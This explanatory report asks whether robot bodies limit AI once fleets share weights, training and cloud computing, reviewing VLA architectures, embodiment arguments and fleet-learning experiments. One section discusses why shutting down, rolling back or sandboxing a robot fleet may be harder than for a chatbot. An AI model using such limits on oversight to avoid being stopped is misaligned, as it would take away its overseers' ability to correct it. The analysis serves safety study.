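# Does a robot body constrain an AI when fleets share learning and computing?

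## What does it mean to say that a body constrains an AI?

Embodied AI, or physical AI, is artificial intelligence that senses and acts on the physical world through a machine such as a robot arm, drone, self-driving car or humanoid. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) place it where two older fields overlap. Classical industrial robots have bodies but little autonomy, while chatbots and software agents can reason and plan but have no bodies. They acknowledge that the term is partly a marketing device for setting recent products apart from traditional robotics. An embodied system works in a closed loop, in which it senses its surroundings, acts, senses what the action changed, and acts again.

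Some people argue that a body of this kind limits an AI. A body is in one place at a time, gathers experience at the pace of the physical world, and moves no faster than its motors allow. An AI that had to work through such bodies would therefore have limits that a program spread across data centres does not. Others argue nearly the reverse, that AI becomes harder to control once it has bodies. To weigh these views, we first need to know which part of a modern robot is the AI and which part is the body, and the two are easier to separate than the word "robot" suggests.

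### From an instruction to a movement

Suppose someone asks a two-armed kitchen robot to peel vegetables. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for this kind of work from the company Physical Intelligence. The robot has a forward-facing camera and one on each wrist, and wheeled versions also have a rear-facing one. Software resizes the images to 448 by 448 pixels and passes them to the model along with the current position of every joint.

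The instruction is text and contains more than a person would say aloud. The sample prompt that Ai and colleagues give includes the task (peel vegetables) and the next step (pick up the peeler). It also sets the length of the whole job at 8,000 timesteps, or two minutes and forty seconds on a robot that takes fifty steps a second, and requires a quality of five out of five with no mistakes. A second model, or a person standing by, supplies the next step and changes it as the job goes on.

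A policy is a model that takes what a robot senses, together with its instruction, and outputs the robot's movements. When the input is camera images and language, roboticists call it a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which has already learned from large amounts of pictures and text how the two relate, and train it further on recordings of people steering robots through tasks by remote control. In *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (2026), Bear Häon and Kaylene Stocking, founders of the Physical AI Safety Institute, describe one popular method, in which developers make the least-used symbols in the model's vocabulary stand for robot movements. π0.7 instead has a separate component for movement, an "action expert" that works alongside a vision-language model several times its size.

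Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference means running the trained model to get an output, in this case the robot's next actions.

Each inference of π0.7 produces an action chunk, a sequence of future actions fifty steps long. On a robot that takes fifty steps a second, a chunk covers one second of movement. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 steps (0.3 or 0.5 seconds) before switching to a new chunk, which the policy has computed from more recent images. According to *Rho* (2026), which presents another VLA, whoever deploys the robot chooses how much of a chunk to use before replanning.

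A low-level controller turns the chunk, which is a table of numbers, into motion. Ai and colleagues' robots use a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, a standard control method that involves no learning. It drives each motor harder the further the joint is from its target, and damps the movement more the faster the joint is turning. The gripper closes on the peeler, the cameras record the change, and the next inference starts from there.

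*Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) distinguishes two ways of timing these steps. The robot can wait while the model computes the next chunk, or the model can compute it while the robot is still carrying out the current one. Computing ahead keeps the robot moving, but the motion can jolt where one chunk meets the next, and the new chunk is based on slightly old images. π0.7 computes ahead. An inference takes 38 to 127 milliseconds on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, and Ai and colleagues trained the model to allow for delays of up to 240 milliseconds.

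Larger systems add a planner above the model that controls movement. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes three models from Google DeepMind. One handles conversation, breaks a job into steps and checks progress. A VLA turns each step into movement, and a smaller VLA runs on the robot itself for places without a good network. Asked to put a watering can into a bin on a low shelf, Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and puts it in the bin.

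### The model and the machine

The robot in the kitchen combines a machine and a model. The machine has a particular weight and arm length, wears out with use, and stands only in that kitchen. The model is a file. π0.7 has about five billion parameters, which would fill about ten gigabytes at two bytes each. The file can be copied exactly, unlike a robot, which differs even from others off the same production line.

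The notation that Ai and colleagues use shows this division. They write the policy, slightly simplified here, as π_θ(a | o, C), the probability of an action chunk *a* given recent observations *o* and a prompt *C*. The observations come from one robot's cameras and joints, and the actions go to the same robot's motors. The weights, θ, are not specific to any one robot. Ai and colleagues ran π0.7 on wheeled robots with two arms, fixed pairs of light arms, and a pair of longer, much heavier industrial arms.

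"A body constrains an AI" could therefore mean just that a robot can do only what its body allows, which nobody disputes. The safety argument depends on a stronger claim, that the limits of the bodies also limit the model that runs them. The difference between these claims is small for a single robot but large for a fleet, which is a group of robots under one operator or one shared model.

### The claim and its advocates

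The LessWrong essay *Embodiment is Not a Hurdle to AGI* states the claim directly in a page or two, while others tend to leave it as an intuition. LessWrong is a forum where people discuss rationality and the risks of AI, and AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. GreaterWrong, another site that carries the forum's posts, lists the essay in its *Embodiment* index as *Embodiment as Alignment*, by Atoz Studio, dated 1 September 2025. The index shows no comments on the essay, which suggests it is not a landmark in the field.

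Atoz Studio suggests, as a "what if", that a body constrains a mind in two ways. It limits experience, because eyes, ears and skin let in only a narrow stream of what is going on, in one place and in chronological order, which keeps the mind at a scale people can comprehend. It also limits agency, the power to act, because nerve signals, muscle contractions and the cup's inertia come between the wish to move a cup and its movement. An intelligence made of pure information might have no such buffer, and its actions might look instantaneous and universal to us.

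The part about experience relies on ideas about consciousness that would be hard to test on any machine. A more modest version, about how much of the world a system takes in and through how many bodies at once, is open to evidence. The part about agency is already a claim about physics and engineering.

Atoz Studio's essay treats embodiment as a matter of degree. AI in phones, cars and factory robots is towards the embodied end because it is "still physically tied to local machines", while models that run across networks with no single point of control are towards the other end. The author thinks the search for efficiency is steadily pushing AI towards the networked end, removing limits that nobody designed or thought to keep. The author recommends that researchers treat embodiment as a deliberate design principle, but does not ask them to confine an AGI to one humanoid body, and calls that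 an extreme solution. Much of this argument depends on whether factory robots really belong at the embodied end.

Josh Bongard, a computer scientist at the University of Vermont known for xenobots, small robots made of living cells, also thinks that bodies make AI safer, but for a different reason. In an interview with FARSIGHT, a magazine about the future, Bongard calls AI without embodiment unsafe because it has no "skin in the game". Bongard argues that people's knowledge of their own fragility informs everything they do, and that a machine that does not register that it may be at risk is dangerous. On this view, vulnerability is the constraint, and being in one place hardly matters; Bongard's favourite screen portrayal of future machines is a swarm of tiny robots.

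Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) try to explain, in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, how having something to lose could lead an agent to behave well. They start from two conditions. First, an embodied agent's sensors, policy and moving parts all belong to the environment, so events there can damage them. Second, the agent can enter states from which it cannot recover, and nobody outside can reset it. An agent that must avoid such states benefits from keeping its options open. The researchers measure this as "empowerment", the agent's capacity to influence the variety of future states of its environment. Other agents can add to those options or remove them. Over a long enough time, an agent may therefore benefit from protecting others' ability to act, and the researchers argue that this can lead it to care for them.

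The last step of the argument is the weakest. Christov-Moore and colleagues grant that an agent may gain options in the short run by restricting others, but argue that this is frequently a poor strategy in an open-ended world. "Frequently" leaves room for exceptions, which makes the claim a weak basis for the safety of a powerful machine. The argument is still a proposal, and the paper offers a framework for studying the question with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward).

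Whether a body constrains an AI also depends on what counts as the agent. A fall down a lift shaft may destroy the agent if the agent is the robot, but not if it is a set of weights with a copy stored elsewhere.

### A separate thesis about intelligence

Bongard also holds a separate view, that AI needs a body to become fully intelligent. Bongard says an agent will not understand cause and effect very well unless it pushes against the world and the world pushes back. Many cognitive scientists and roboticists accept some version of this embodiment hypothesis, often by analogy with how babies learn.

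That is a thesis about where intelligence comes from, and whether or not it is true, it doesn't settle whether a body holds an AI back. If handling objects does teach a model things it cannot get from text, then putting the model into robots would make it more able, perhaps even at tasks that have nothing to do with robots. Anyone who favors bodies as a way to limit AI would have to count this as a drawback.

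Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, doubt that movement is special in this way. They see no difference in principle between choosing an action in physical space and choosing one in a more abstract space, such as language, and they insist that having a body is not what it means to be embodied. This distinction between having a body and being embodied helps separate two kinds of constraint. The constraint that Atoz Studio describes comes simply from having a body, with its mass and location. Bongard's requires more, since a robot can be breakable and still run a policy that the danger of breaking does not influence.

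### The case that bodies make control harder

*Building safe physical AI* (Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, 2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the same physical facts as a cause for concern. It covers any device that has at least one physical actuator, such as a motor, and acts with some autonomy.

When a chatbot misbehaves, its developer can roll back to an earlier version of the model, limit how often it acts, run it in a sandbox (a sealed environment where its actions have no outside effect), or switch it off. Alt and colleagues expect all of these to be much harder with robots, which are out in the world and can often move about. To shut down or reconfigure a fleet, people may have to go in person to many warehouses, hospitals and private homes, so the response can be no faster than those visits. Keeping every robot permanently connected to a network could avoid the visits,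 but Alt and colleagues point out that this brings security risks and serious privacy concerns. Meanwhile, the consequences of a robot's actions are often irreversible.

Alt and colleagues call the safety implications of embodiment largely unknown, and say only that it *may* make rollback, sandboxing and shut-off harder. They reason from how robots are distributed, and don't cite a fleet that somebody tried and failed to stop. They also have some stake in the risks being large, because they are setting up a laboratory, Convergent Robotics, to work on them. Neither the lack of an example nor this stake makes their reasoning wrong.

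Another post from 2026, *Open Questions in Physical AI Safety*, concedes more to the advocates of bodies, granting that one robot's failure is usually local and bounded, such as one injury or one crash. But the post also argues that the safeguards of digital systems become estimates when actions are physical. A simulator never matches the world exactly, and a log records how the system's sensors and software interpreted an event, which may not be what happened. Even stopping can be wrong, because a drone that simply halts falls out of the sky. And a local failure may not stay local if many robots share the same weights.

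Part of the disagreement is over whether to consider a single robot or a fleet. Atoz Studio describes one body and one cup, while Alt and colleagues describe a fleet spread across many buildings.

### Six premises

The limits of a robot's body are limits on the AI that runs it only if six premises about robots and the models inside them are true. The advocates mostly take these premises for granted.

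1. **A robot learns only from its own experience.** If this holds, each robot has a single stream of data to learn from, which it gathers in one place at ordinary speed. That is the nearest thing in engineering to Atoz Studio's bounded experience. The practice that would contradict it is fleet learning, in which developers improve one shared policy with the experience of many robots and send the result back to all of them.

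2. **A robot's skills belong to its kind of body.** "Embodiment" has a narrow sense in robotics: it means a robot's particular joints, grippers and sensors and the way they are arranged. On this premise, what a model learns with one embodiment is of little use with another, and every new design has to begin again. Two sorts of evidence bear on it. In cross-embodiment training, developers train one policy on data from many kinds of body. In a zero-shot test, a robot attempts a task for which the model has had no training examples on that robot.

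3. **A robot's computing happens inside it.** The battery and the processor that the body can carry would then cap the size of the model, and anyone who cut the robot's power would stop the model too. Engineers speak of on-board inference when the model runs on the robot, edge inference when it runs on a server nearby, and cloud inference when it runs in a distant data centre.

4. **A change, a fault or a switch-off touches one machine.** For a bent gripper this is plainly so. For software it depends on how the operator runs the fleet. A remote update replaces a robot's software or weights over a network, and it can go to many robots at once. A common-mode failure is one cause that makes many machines fail together. This premise matters to both sides, since a fleet that people can only switch off robot by robot is local in just the way that troubles Alt and colleagues.

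5. **Physical action and physical learning are slow and costly.** Here Atoz Studio's buffer of muscle and inertia turns into motors, payloads and repair bills. FARSIGHT remarks that robots advance more slowly than other AI because hardware breaks down in ways that software does not, and Parada admits that Google DeepMind's robots still have some way to go in speed of movement. Learning and acting may need separate treatment. A model could be slow to acquire a skill and then exercise it in a thousand places on the same afternoon.

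6. **Having a body takes the place of other ways of acting.** An AI "in a robot" would on this premise act through arms and wheels, and would not also send messages, write code or place orders. People seldom state it, perhaps because it is how robots work in films.

Each of the first five premises describes a separate constraint and can be assessed on its own, so if one is false, the others may still hold. For instance, physical action could still be slow even if skills moved freely between bodies. The sixth premise extends the robot's limits to the AI as a whole. If a model that drives robots can also act by other routes, the slowness of robots limits only what it does through them.

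### Capability and reach

There is one more ambiguity in the claim. When someone says that a body constrains an AI, what is it that becomes smaller?

A body might constrain an AI's capability, which is how well it performs a task, or its reach, which is the range of places, systems and people it can affect. Ai and colleagues measure capability when they score a robot's peeling of a vegetable out of nine. The robot gets one point for picking up the peeler, up to four for the share of the skin it removes, one for putting the vegetable in a bowl and up to three for scraping the waste into the bin. This score doesn't measure reach, because none of the points depends on whether the AI's weights are running in one kitchen or ten thousand.

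*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes the planner that Google DeepMind released together with Gemini Robotics 2. In one test, the planner has to judge from video how much of a task a robot has completed, in five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%. It is right 57.4% of the time, which beats the rival models in the comparison, but a human supervisor would be expected to do better. Yet the planner can hand work to any VLA that a developer connects to it, coordinate robots of different kinds, and call Google Search or any other function the developer defines, which might move an arm or send an email. The model's reach depends on those connections, which the video test doesn't measure.

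Robots with high capability but almost no reach are just as easy to find. An example is an arm that does one task quickly and precisely but is bolted to the floor behind a safety fence and has no network connection.

A finding about an AI's capability therefore does not carry over to its reach. If robots learn slowly, that limits what a model can do for a time, but it does not determine how many places the model can act in once it has learned. Häon and Stocking are concerned about reach. An AI without a body has to persuade someone to act before anything happens in the physical world, and a good enough robot removes that step. They add that persuasion would still be easier for today's leading systems, because skilled handling of objects is so difficult. In this case low capability keeps reach small, but it does not always do so. Perlo and colleagues point out that a mobile robot can collect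 data well beyond what fixed cameras and microphones pick up, and it does not need to be skilled at handling objects to do this.

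## Does what one robot learns stay in that robot?

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Geoffrey Hinton (2023) argues that digital computers can share what they learn in a way that brains cannot, because exactly the same model can run on many machines. This takes a lot of energy and precise manufacturing. A computer could save energy by relying on the quirks of its own hardware, much as a brain does, but its knowledge would then fit only that hardware and would be lost when the hardware failed. Another machine could acquire the knowledge only by learning to imitate the first one's outputs, which is slow.

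Identical digital copies have a shortcut. Each can study different data, and they can then pool the results by averaging the changes to their weights. If θ stands for the weights that K copies start from, and Δₖ for the change that copy k makes after studying its own data, every copy moves to

θ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_K) / K

Averaging the copies' changes works because the copies start out identical, so the thousandth weight has the same role in all of them. If each change is a single step of ordinary gradient descent on an equal amount of data, the average equals the step one copy would have taken using all the data. Two brains have no matching list of connections to average, so people have to teach each other by talking and showing.

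Hinton says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. In the abstract for the University of Bristol's 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, he went further and called digital copies "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". Neither abstract gives a calculation behind these figures, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

A robot policy is also a file of weights, so the argument applies to it, but it shows only that sharing is possible. Someone still has to gather the robots' experience and train on it, and what one robot learns has to be useful to another robot in a different place with slightly different motors and cameras.

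Roboticists began pooling robots' experience well before VLAs existed. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues, 2026) mentions two projects from 2017 in which several robots learned together, and QT-Opt, a 2018 system that learned to grasp objects from real robots' attempts. By 2023 a fleet of mobile robots was learning to sort waste in office buildings. According to *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), systems like QT-Opt mostly handled short tasks and learned them largely from scratch. The 2026 experiments start with a VLA that can already do many things passably, and use the fleet to make it reliable.

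### The fleet-learning loop

*SOP* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical loop. SOP stands for Scalable Online Post-training, and post-training means further training of a model that has already learned general skills. Every robot starts with a copy of the same policy, already trained on about 160 hours of recordings of restocking shop shelves, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes.

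Suppose one of the robots is restocking a freezer. A single attempt at the task is called an episode. As the robot works, its own computer records the camera images, joint positions and actions. A person watches and can take over by remote control when the robot is about to fail, in which case the recording includes the correction.

When the episode ends, it needs a label for success or failure. Wang and colleagues, who use a similar loop, turn this label into the system's only reward, which is 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

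The robot's computer then uploads the whole episode to cloud storage, and the central learner, a program that runs on data-centre chips, receives a message that the episode has arrived. In an eight-hour run with 16 robots, Wang and colleagues measured a median delay of 41 seconds between the end of an episode and when the learner could use it. The delay was at most 148 seconds for 99% of episodes.

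The learner adjusts the policy's weights using batches drawn from both new and old recordings. Pan and colleagues give each task an equal share of every batch, so that training on freezer tasks doesn't make the policy worse at folding laundry. New recordings make up 20% to 80% of each task's share, with a higher proportion when the policy predicts them badly.

Finally, the learner sends the new version back to every robot. Pan and colleagues do this after every 25 training steps and save time by sending only the parts of the model that have changed, about 780 megabytes. In the run that Wang and colleagues measured, a new version took a median of 38 seconds to reach a robot. The robot loads it between episodes, because switching versions halfway through a task would spoil the recording.

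In this loop the robot does no learning. It gathers recordings and runs the last version it received, and the weights change in a data centre. The loop also differs from Hinton's scheme because the robots send their raw experience to one place, instead of each working out a change to the weights and then averaging the changes.

### Learning from a fleet of 96 robots

In October 2026, Yu and colleagues from Tsinghua University, the Chinese robot maker AgiBot and the company Infinigence AI reported a version of the loop, called Collective Experience Learning, with up to 96 robots. They wanted to know whether a fleet can keep improving from its own attempts after people stop demonstrating the right movements.

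The robots, all two-armed AgiBot G2s, worked at tables on five tasks: putting flowers in a vase, folding a T-shirt, plugging in a phone charger, screwing together a stool, and packing a phone and its accessories into a box. Each task had its own policy, based on π0, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence. Training had three stages. First, each policy imitated human demonstrations, which gave a mean success rate of 36.3%. Next, people watched the robots and took over when something went wrong, and each policy trained on those corrections. That raised the mean to 81.0%. In the third stage, people stopped supplying actions, and each policy learned from the robots' own actions. The mean rose to 97.3%.

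In the third stage, Yu and colleagues train only on successful episodes, because a label of "failed" doesn't indicate what the robot should have done, and copying failed actions would be harmful. They use the failures to choose which parts of the successful episodes to practise.

When an episode fails, the software takes a clip of up to three seconds that ends a third of a second before the recording does. (The very last frames may show only the aftermath.) It turns each frame of the clip into a list of numbers that describes what the cameras saw and how the joints were bent, and does the same for the successful episodes that the fleet has collected. It then looks in each successful episode for the stretch that best matches the clip. If d(i, j) is the distance between frame i of the failed clip and frame j of a successful episode, the lowest total distance for a match that ends at that pair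 of frames is

D(i, j) = d(i, j) + min{ D(i−1, j−1), D(i−1, j−2) }

The two options in the brackets let the successful episode advance by one or two frames for each frame of the clip, so a robot that made the same movement at half the speed still matches. The software keeps the ten best stretches and adds a second of recording to both ends of each.

Every action chunk in the successful episodes has a priority. After each search, the software multiplies the old priority by 0.88 and adds the share of the chunk that lies inside the retrieved stretches. The learner samples chunks in proportion to their priorities, so the policy trains most on the moments where the fleet has recently been failing. In one of the researchers' examples, a robot fumbles with the lid of a phone box until it topples, and the search returns three episodes in which the lid went on properly. The failure and the successes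 can come from different robots.

This selection made a large difference. With 16 robots packing phones, the full method reached 86.7%. When the researchers switched retrieval off and sampled all successes equally, the result was 64.2%, below the policy's starting 79.2%. Pooled experience was therefore of little use by itself. Yu and colleagues also prove that retrieval helps, but the proof covers only one small training step and assumes that the search gives more weight to the stages where the policy fails more. That assumption is much of what needs testing, so the experiment is better evidence.

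The researchers tested every policy on two robots that had supplied no training data, with 60 trials on each. The first two columns of figures below show success rates in percent before the third stage, and the others show the rates after it for fleets of different sizes.

| Task | Demonstrations only | After human corrections | 4 robots | 8 robots | 16 robots | Largest fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
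| Flower arranging | 35.8 | 98.3 | 96.7 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.2 (16 robots) |
| T-shirt folding | 65.0 | 85.8 | 83.3 | 94.2 | 98.3 | 98.3 (16 robots) |
| Phone charging | 15.8 | 60.0 | 90.0 | 95.0 | 97.5 | 97.5 (16 robots) |
| Stool assembly | 63.3 | 81.7 | not tried | 75.0 | 92.5 | 93.3 (32 robots) |
| Phone packaging | 1.7 | 79.2 | 50.8 | 70.8 | 86.7 | 98.3 (96 robots) |

The tests on new robots are the most direct evidence against premise 1. Two robots that had never contributed an episode each packed a phone correctly in 59 of 60 trials. For comparison, six people remotely operating the same kind of robot succeeded in 75% of their attempts at this task and in about 81% across all five tasks.

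### Where more robots did not help

On phone packaging, the success rate rose with fleet size, from 86.7% with 16 robots to 92.5% with 32, 95.0% with 64 and 98.3% with 96. But Yu and colleagues kept the collection time per robot fixed, so larger fleets also supplied more data. The experiment doesn't show whether 16 robots would have done as well as 96 if they had worked six times as long.

Small fleets could make the policy worse. With eight robots, the third stage lowered success from 81.7% to 75.0% on stool assembly and from 79.2% to 70.8% on phone packaging. The smallest fleet the researchers tried ended up doing worse than its starting policy on all five tasks, although the gaps for flowers and T-shirts are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers suggest that a small fleet doesn't collect enough varied successes to match the failures it meets.

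The second stage, learning from human corrections, hit a different limit. On phone charging, it reached 59.2% with both four and eight robots. On stool assembly, it reached 80.0% with both four and eight robots but fell to 63.3% with sixteen. This may be because people can watch only so many robots at once, though Yu and colleagues did not test that explanation.

The single-robot results come closest to supporting premise 1. When the corrections came from only one robot, the stool policy fell from 63.3% to 1.7% on the two test robots. The researchers think the policy may have overfitted to one workstation and one operator's habits. So what a robot learns alone can be of little use to another robot, even one of the same model. But the cause here was narrow data, and adding recordings from a few more robots removed most of the problem.

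One robot can also do fairly well with the right method. Yu and colleagues had a single robot improve the same starting policies by reinforcement learning with human corrections. It averaged 85.0% over the five tasks, against 97.3% for the fleets. On phone packaging it also reached 85.0%, more than the fleets of four and eight robots that worked without corrections. The single robot had only 30 to 100 episodes per task, so the comparison between one robot and many is not an even one.

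In the third stage, people still labelled the outcomes, watched for danger and reset the scene after each attempt. The 96-robot run produced 9,834 episodes of unpacking phone boxes in one day.

### The cloud link and the faults

In this experiment the policy ran in a data centre, not on the robots. It ran on six servers with a total of 48 Nvidia A800 chips, and the same servers did the training. A dedicated 30-gigabit-per-second line connected them to the hall where the robots worked.

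For each action chunk, a robot sent about 0.45 megabytes of images over the line and got a short list of movements back. After each episode, it sent the full recording, which was about 1.58 gigabytes for phone packaging. The fleet finished about 24 episodes a minute, so the recordings alone would have used around 5 gigabits per second, or a sixth of the line's capacity.

Yu and colleagues found that sending an observation took less than 20 milliseconds in 95% of cases. Replies were slower, with 83% taking between 200 and 250 milliseconds and fewer than 1% taking more than a second. These times include waiting and computing as well as network transmission. A quarter-second delay matters little in a job that lasts two or three minutes, but it is more than half the time a phone takes to fall from a table to the floor, which is about 0.4 seconds.

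Over the working day, the researchers recorded 30 faults on 22 of the 96 robots. Nineteen began with a computer or the network, nine with hardware such as a joint or a battery, and two with a robot that wasn't ready. Some faults hit several robots together. For example, late in the afternoon, four robots stopped within two minutes of each other when a computer ran out of memory, and they did not return. If faults that began together are counted as one event, there was one event every 22 minutes on average.

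Even so, the fleet lost only 8.3 of about 660 robot-hours to faults, or 1.3%. In the ten minutes after a typical fault, it completed 99% as many episodes as in the ten minutes before, and this figure never fell below 88%. The design keeps each fault local. A robot's unfinished episode stays on its own computer until it has a label, so a crash loses one attempt and leaves nothing to clean up in the cloud. The software also gives each restarted control program a new identity and discards any movements that the servers computed for the old one, because the robot could otherwise carry out a movement meant for a scene that no longer exists.

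The robots also never wait for each other. The researchers replayed the day's record to see what would have happened if each update had required a finished episode from every robot, and found that the fleet would have collected only 33% as many episodes. Most of that loss came from differences in episode and reset length, and little from faults.

The 1.3% covers faults in particular robots and the computers near them. It does not cover failures of the servers or the line itself, which all 96 robots depended on.

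### Two smaller fleets

In a January 2026 paper, Pan and colleagues used ten robots and a single policy for all three kinds of work. After three hours of fleet learning with human corrections, the success rates were 94%, 96% and 98%. In a separate test that started from a weaker policy, 80 more hours of human demonstrations raised success from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of fleet learning raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. Unlike demonstrations, which show the task going well, a fleet's recordings include the mistakes that this particular policy makes.

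They also measured how much time extra robots save. To reach 80% success at restocking, one robot needed 173.6 minutes, two needed 126.5 and four needed 71.7. Pan and colleagues call this near-linear, which seems generous, since four robots were only 2.4 times as fast as one. The four robots also used more robot time in total, about 287 minutes compared with 174 for one. The researchers left open whether the gains would continue in much larger fleets, but the phone-packaging results suggest that they can.

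Wang and colleagues ran one policy on 16 robots across eight tasks. Four were kinds of shop restocking, and four were longer jobs: brewing tea, making fruit juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes. After four hours, or about 60 robot-hours of new recordings, the policy's average score was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for a policy trained only on demonstrations.

The 95% figure mixes two measures, though people often quote such figures as success rates. It combines the share of restocking episodes that succeeded with an average over steps for the longer jobs, where a step that needed a second try counts as half. The tea score of 0.89 therefore doesn't mean that the robots served tea properly 89 times in 100. The longer jobs together averaged 0.91, up from 0.68.

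Wang and colleagues also make more direct use of failures. Alongside the policy they train a critic, a model that estimates how likely a given action chunk is to lead to success in the end. The policy then shifts towards the actions that the critic rates highly:

π*(a | s) ∝ π_β(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a) / λ)

Here π_β(a | s) is the probability that the starting policy gives to action chunk *a* in situation *s*, Q is the critic's estimate, and λ sets how strongly that estimate counts. Actions the starting policy would never take remain ruled out, and among the rest, those the critic rates higher become more likely.

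If fifteen robots in a fleet fail at a step and one succeeds, averaging their outcomes nearly hides the success from the critic. Wang and colleagues instead have the critic learn from the whole spread of outcomes and aim at a point towards the upper end, which gives the one success more influence. With this change, the score on the longer jobs was 0.91, compared with 0.78 for a more conventional method.

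The experiments had different results with human corrections. Corrections were enough to bring the ten-robot fleet close to perfect performance. In the 16-robot experiment, a policy that learned from corrections scored only 0.73 on the longer jobs and did slightly worse on the tea task than one trained on demonstrations alone. Wang and colleagues suspect that people correct the same mistake inconsistently.

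AgiBot took part in all three experiments, and it sells robots, so it has an interest in showing that more robots are better. Only Yu and colleagues report tests on robots that had supplied no data, and their robots all worked in one hall on prepared tasks. A fleet spread over thousands of homes would meet far more variety, which could make its pooled experience richer or just harder to learn from.

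### Sharing without pooling the recordings

All three fleets send raw recordings to a central learner. In a factory this may be acceptable, but a robot in a home would be uploading video of the people who live there. Federated learning, which Google researchers introduced in 2016 for training models on phones, avoids this. The server sends the current weights to the machines. Each machine trains its copy for a while on its own data and returns only the change in the weights. The server averages these changes, giving more weight to machines with more data:

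θ_new = θ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

where nₖ is the amount of data on machine k and n is the total. The server then sends out the new weights, and the cycle repeats. This is almost exactly the sharing that Hinton describes, with the data left where they are.

The method has drawbacks. Each robot needs enough computing power to train a model, which takes far more than running one. If the copies train for long on very different data, their weights diverge, and the average may not work well for any of them. The changes in the weights can also reveal information about the training data, so operators often add encryption or random noise. Some other methods need the recordings in one place. For example, the retrieval that helped the phone-packing robots so much compares one robot's failure with other robots' successes, frame by frame.

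Federated learning matters for premise 1 because it keeps the data local but shares what robots learn from it. A company could truthfully promise a family that no video of its kitchen will leave the house, and robots elsewhere would still get better because of what happened in that kitchen. A privacy rule about recordings is therefore not enough to make a body bound an AI's experience.

### One mind or many copies?

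Each robot in these experiments acts on readings from its own cameras and joints. It receives nothing from the others except an occasional new version of the weights, so it doesn't immediately know what another robot sees.

Suppose one of the tea-making robots spills the water. The episode has to end and upload to the learner, which then trains on it and publishes a new version. The other robots finish what they are doing before they load that version. This takes minutes, given the delays that Wang and colleagues measured and episodes of three to five minutes. The other robots get a slight change in a very large set of numbers, which also reflects many other episodes, rather than a memory of the spill.

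Tighter coupling may not be desirable. Yu and colleagues varied how often they sent new versions to the fleet. The robots succeeded at phone packaging 86.7% of the time with updates every 500 training steps, 80.0% with updates every 1,500, and only 75.0% with updates every 100. The researchers think that with very frequent updates the fleet may gather too little experience under each version. Their robots can also run different versions at the same time.

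In that experiment, one chip in the shared servers may compute movements for several robots at once, which makes the servers look more like a single mind. But the robots are grouped only for that computation, and the software returns each reply only to the robot that sent the images. The robots also performed unequally despite sharing a policy. During the 96-robot run, robots 3 and 4 succeeded in most of their episodes, while robots 6 and 7 failed in most of theirs.

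Shared learning removes Atoz Studio's "bounded experience" even without a linked mind, though. Each robot still has a narrow stream of experience, in one place and in order, but the policy that comes out of the loop has learned from all the streams. In the 96-robot run, about 65 robots were moving at any time outside the lunch break, so a working day of under seven hours produced roughly 450 hours of activity.

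Premise 1 therefore depends on how people run a robot and has little to do with its body. It holds if the robot has no connection to others, or if its operator never trains on its recordings. It fails once an operator sets up a loop like these, at least among robots of the same model. Each of the three fleets contained only one model.

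## Does a skill stay with the kind of body that learned it?

A fleet of identical robots can share a policy because every number in an action chunk means the same thing on each of them. On a different kind of robot, the same number may mean something else. The fourth column might bend the elbow of an arm with six joints but twist the forearm of an arm with seven. Sometimes most of the columns have no counterpart. *Being-H0.5* (2026) presents a VLA from the BeingBeyond team that covers both a small tabletop arm with six independent movements and a humanoid upper body with 31.

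A movement that works on one robot can go wrong on another, even when their joints match. Physical Intelligence has tried to move skills from light arms to UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier. The UR5e arms also stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge, and take 20 commands a second instead of 50, according to Ai and colleagues. Cameras differ between robots too, so the same cup can appear in a different place and at a different size in the image.

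The best way to do a task can also change with the body. *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (Ai, Christensen and Su, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of transfer. In motion-level transfer, the gripper follows much the same path and only the joints behind it move differently. In strategy-level transfer, the robot has to reach the goal in another way. For example, one robot may unfold a shirt by shaking it, while another can't move fast enough and has to unfold it bit by bit. Even robots of one design differ slightly, so premise 2 is a matter of degree and depends on how much a body can change before a skill stops working.

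He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, a survey of 232 works, borrow a result from learning theory to sort these difficulties. For a rule *h* that makes yes-or-no predictions,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ*

Here ε_S is the rule's error rate on the source (the old robot) and ε_T is its error rate on the target (the new one). The term d measures how much the two robots' data differ, and λ* is the lowest combined error any single rule could have on both. He and Xu use the theorem only as an analogy, because it doesn't cover cases where a robot's mistakes change what it sees next.

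Moving the camera mainly raises d, and training on many camera positions can lower it again. The shirt task raises λ*, because no rule that ignores the body can be right for both the fast robot and the slow one. But if the policy also receives a description of its body, a single rule can make one robot shake the shirt and the other unfold it slowly.

### Pooled recordings and shared commands

In 2023, a collaboration of many laboratories released Open X-Embodiment, a collection of recordings from many kinds of robot, and trained a family of models called RT-X on it. He and Xu put the collection at about a million recorded attempts. The earlier RT-1 project used 13 robots over 17 months to gather about 130,000. Physical Intelligence later trained π0, the model behind the phone-packing fleet, on the collection and its own recordings from eight robots.

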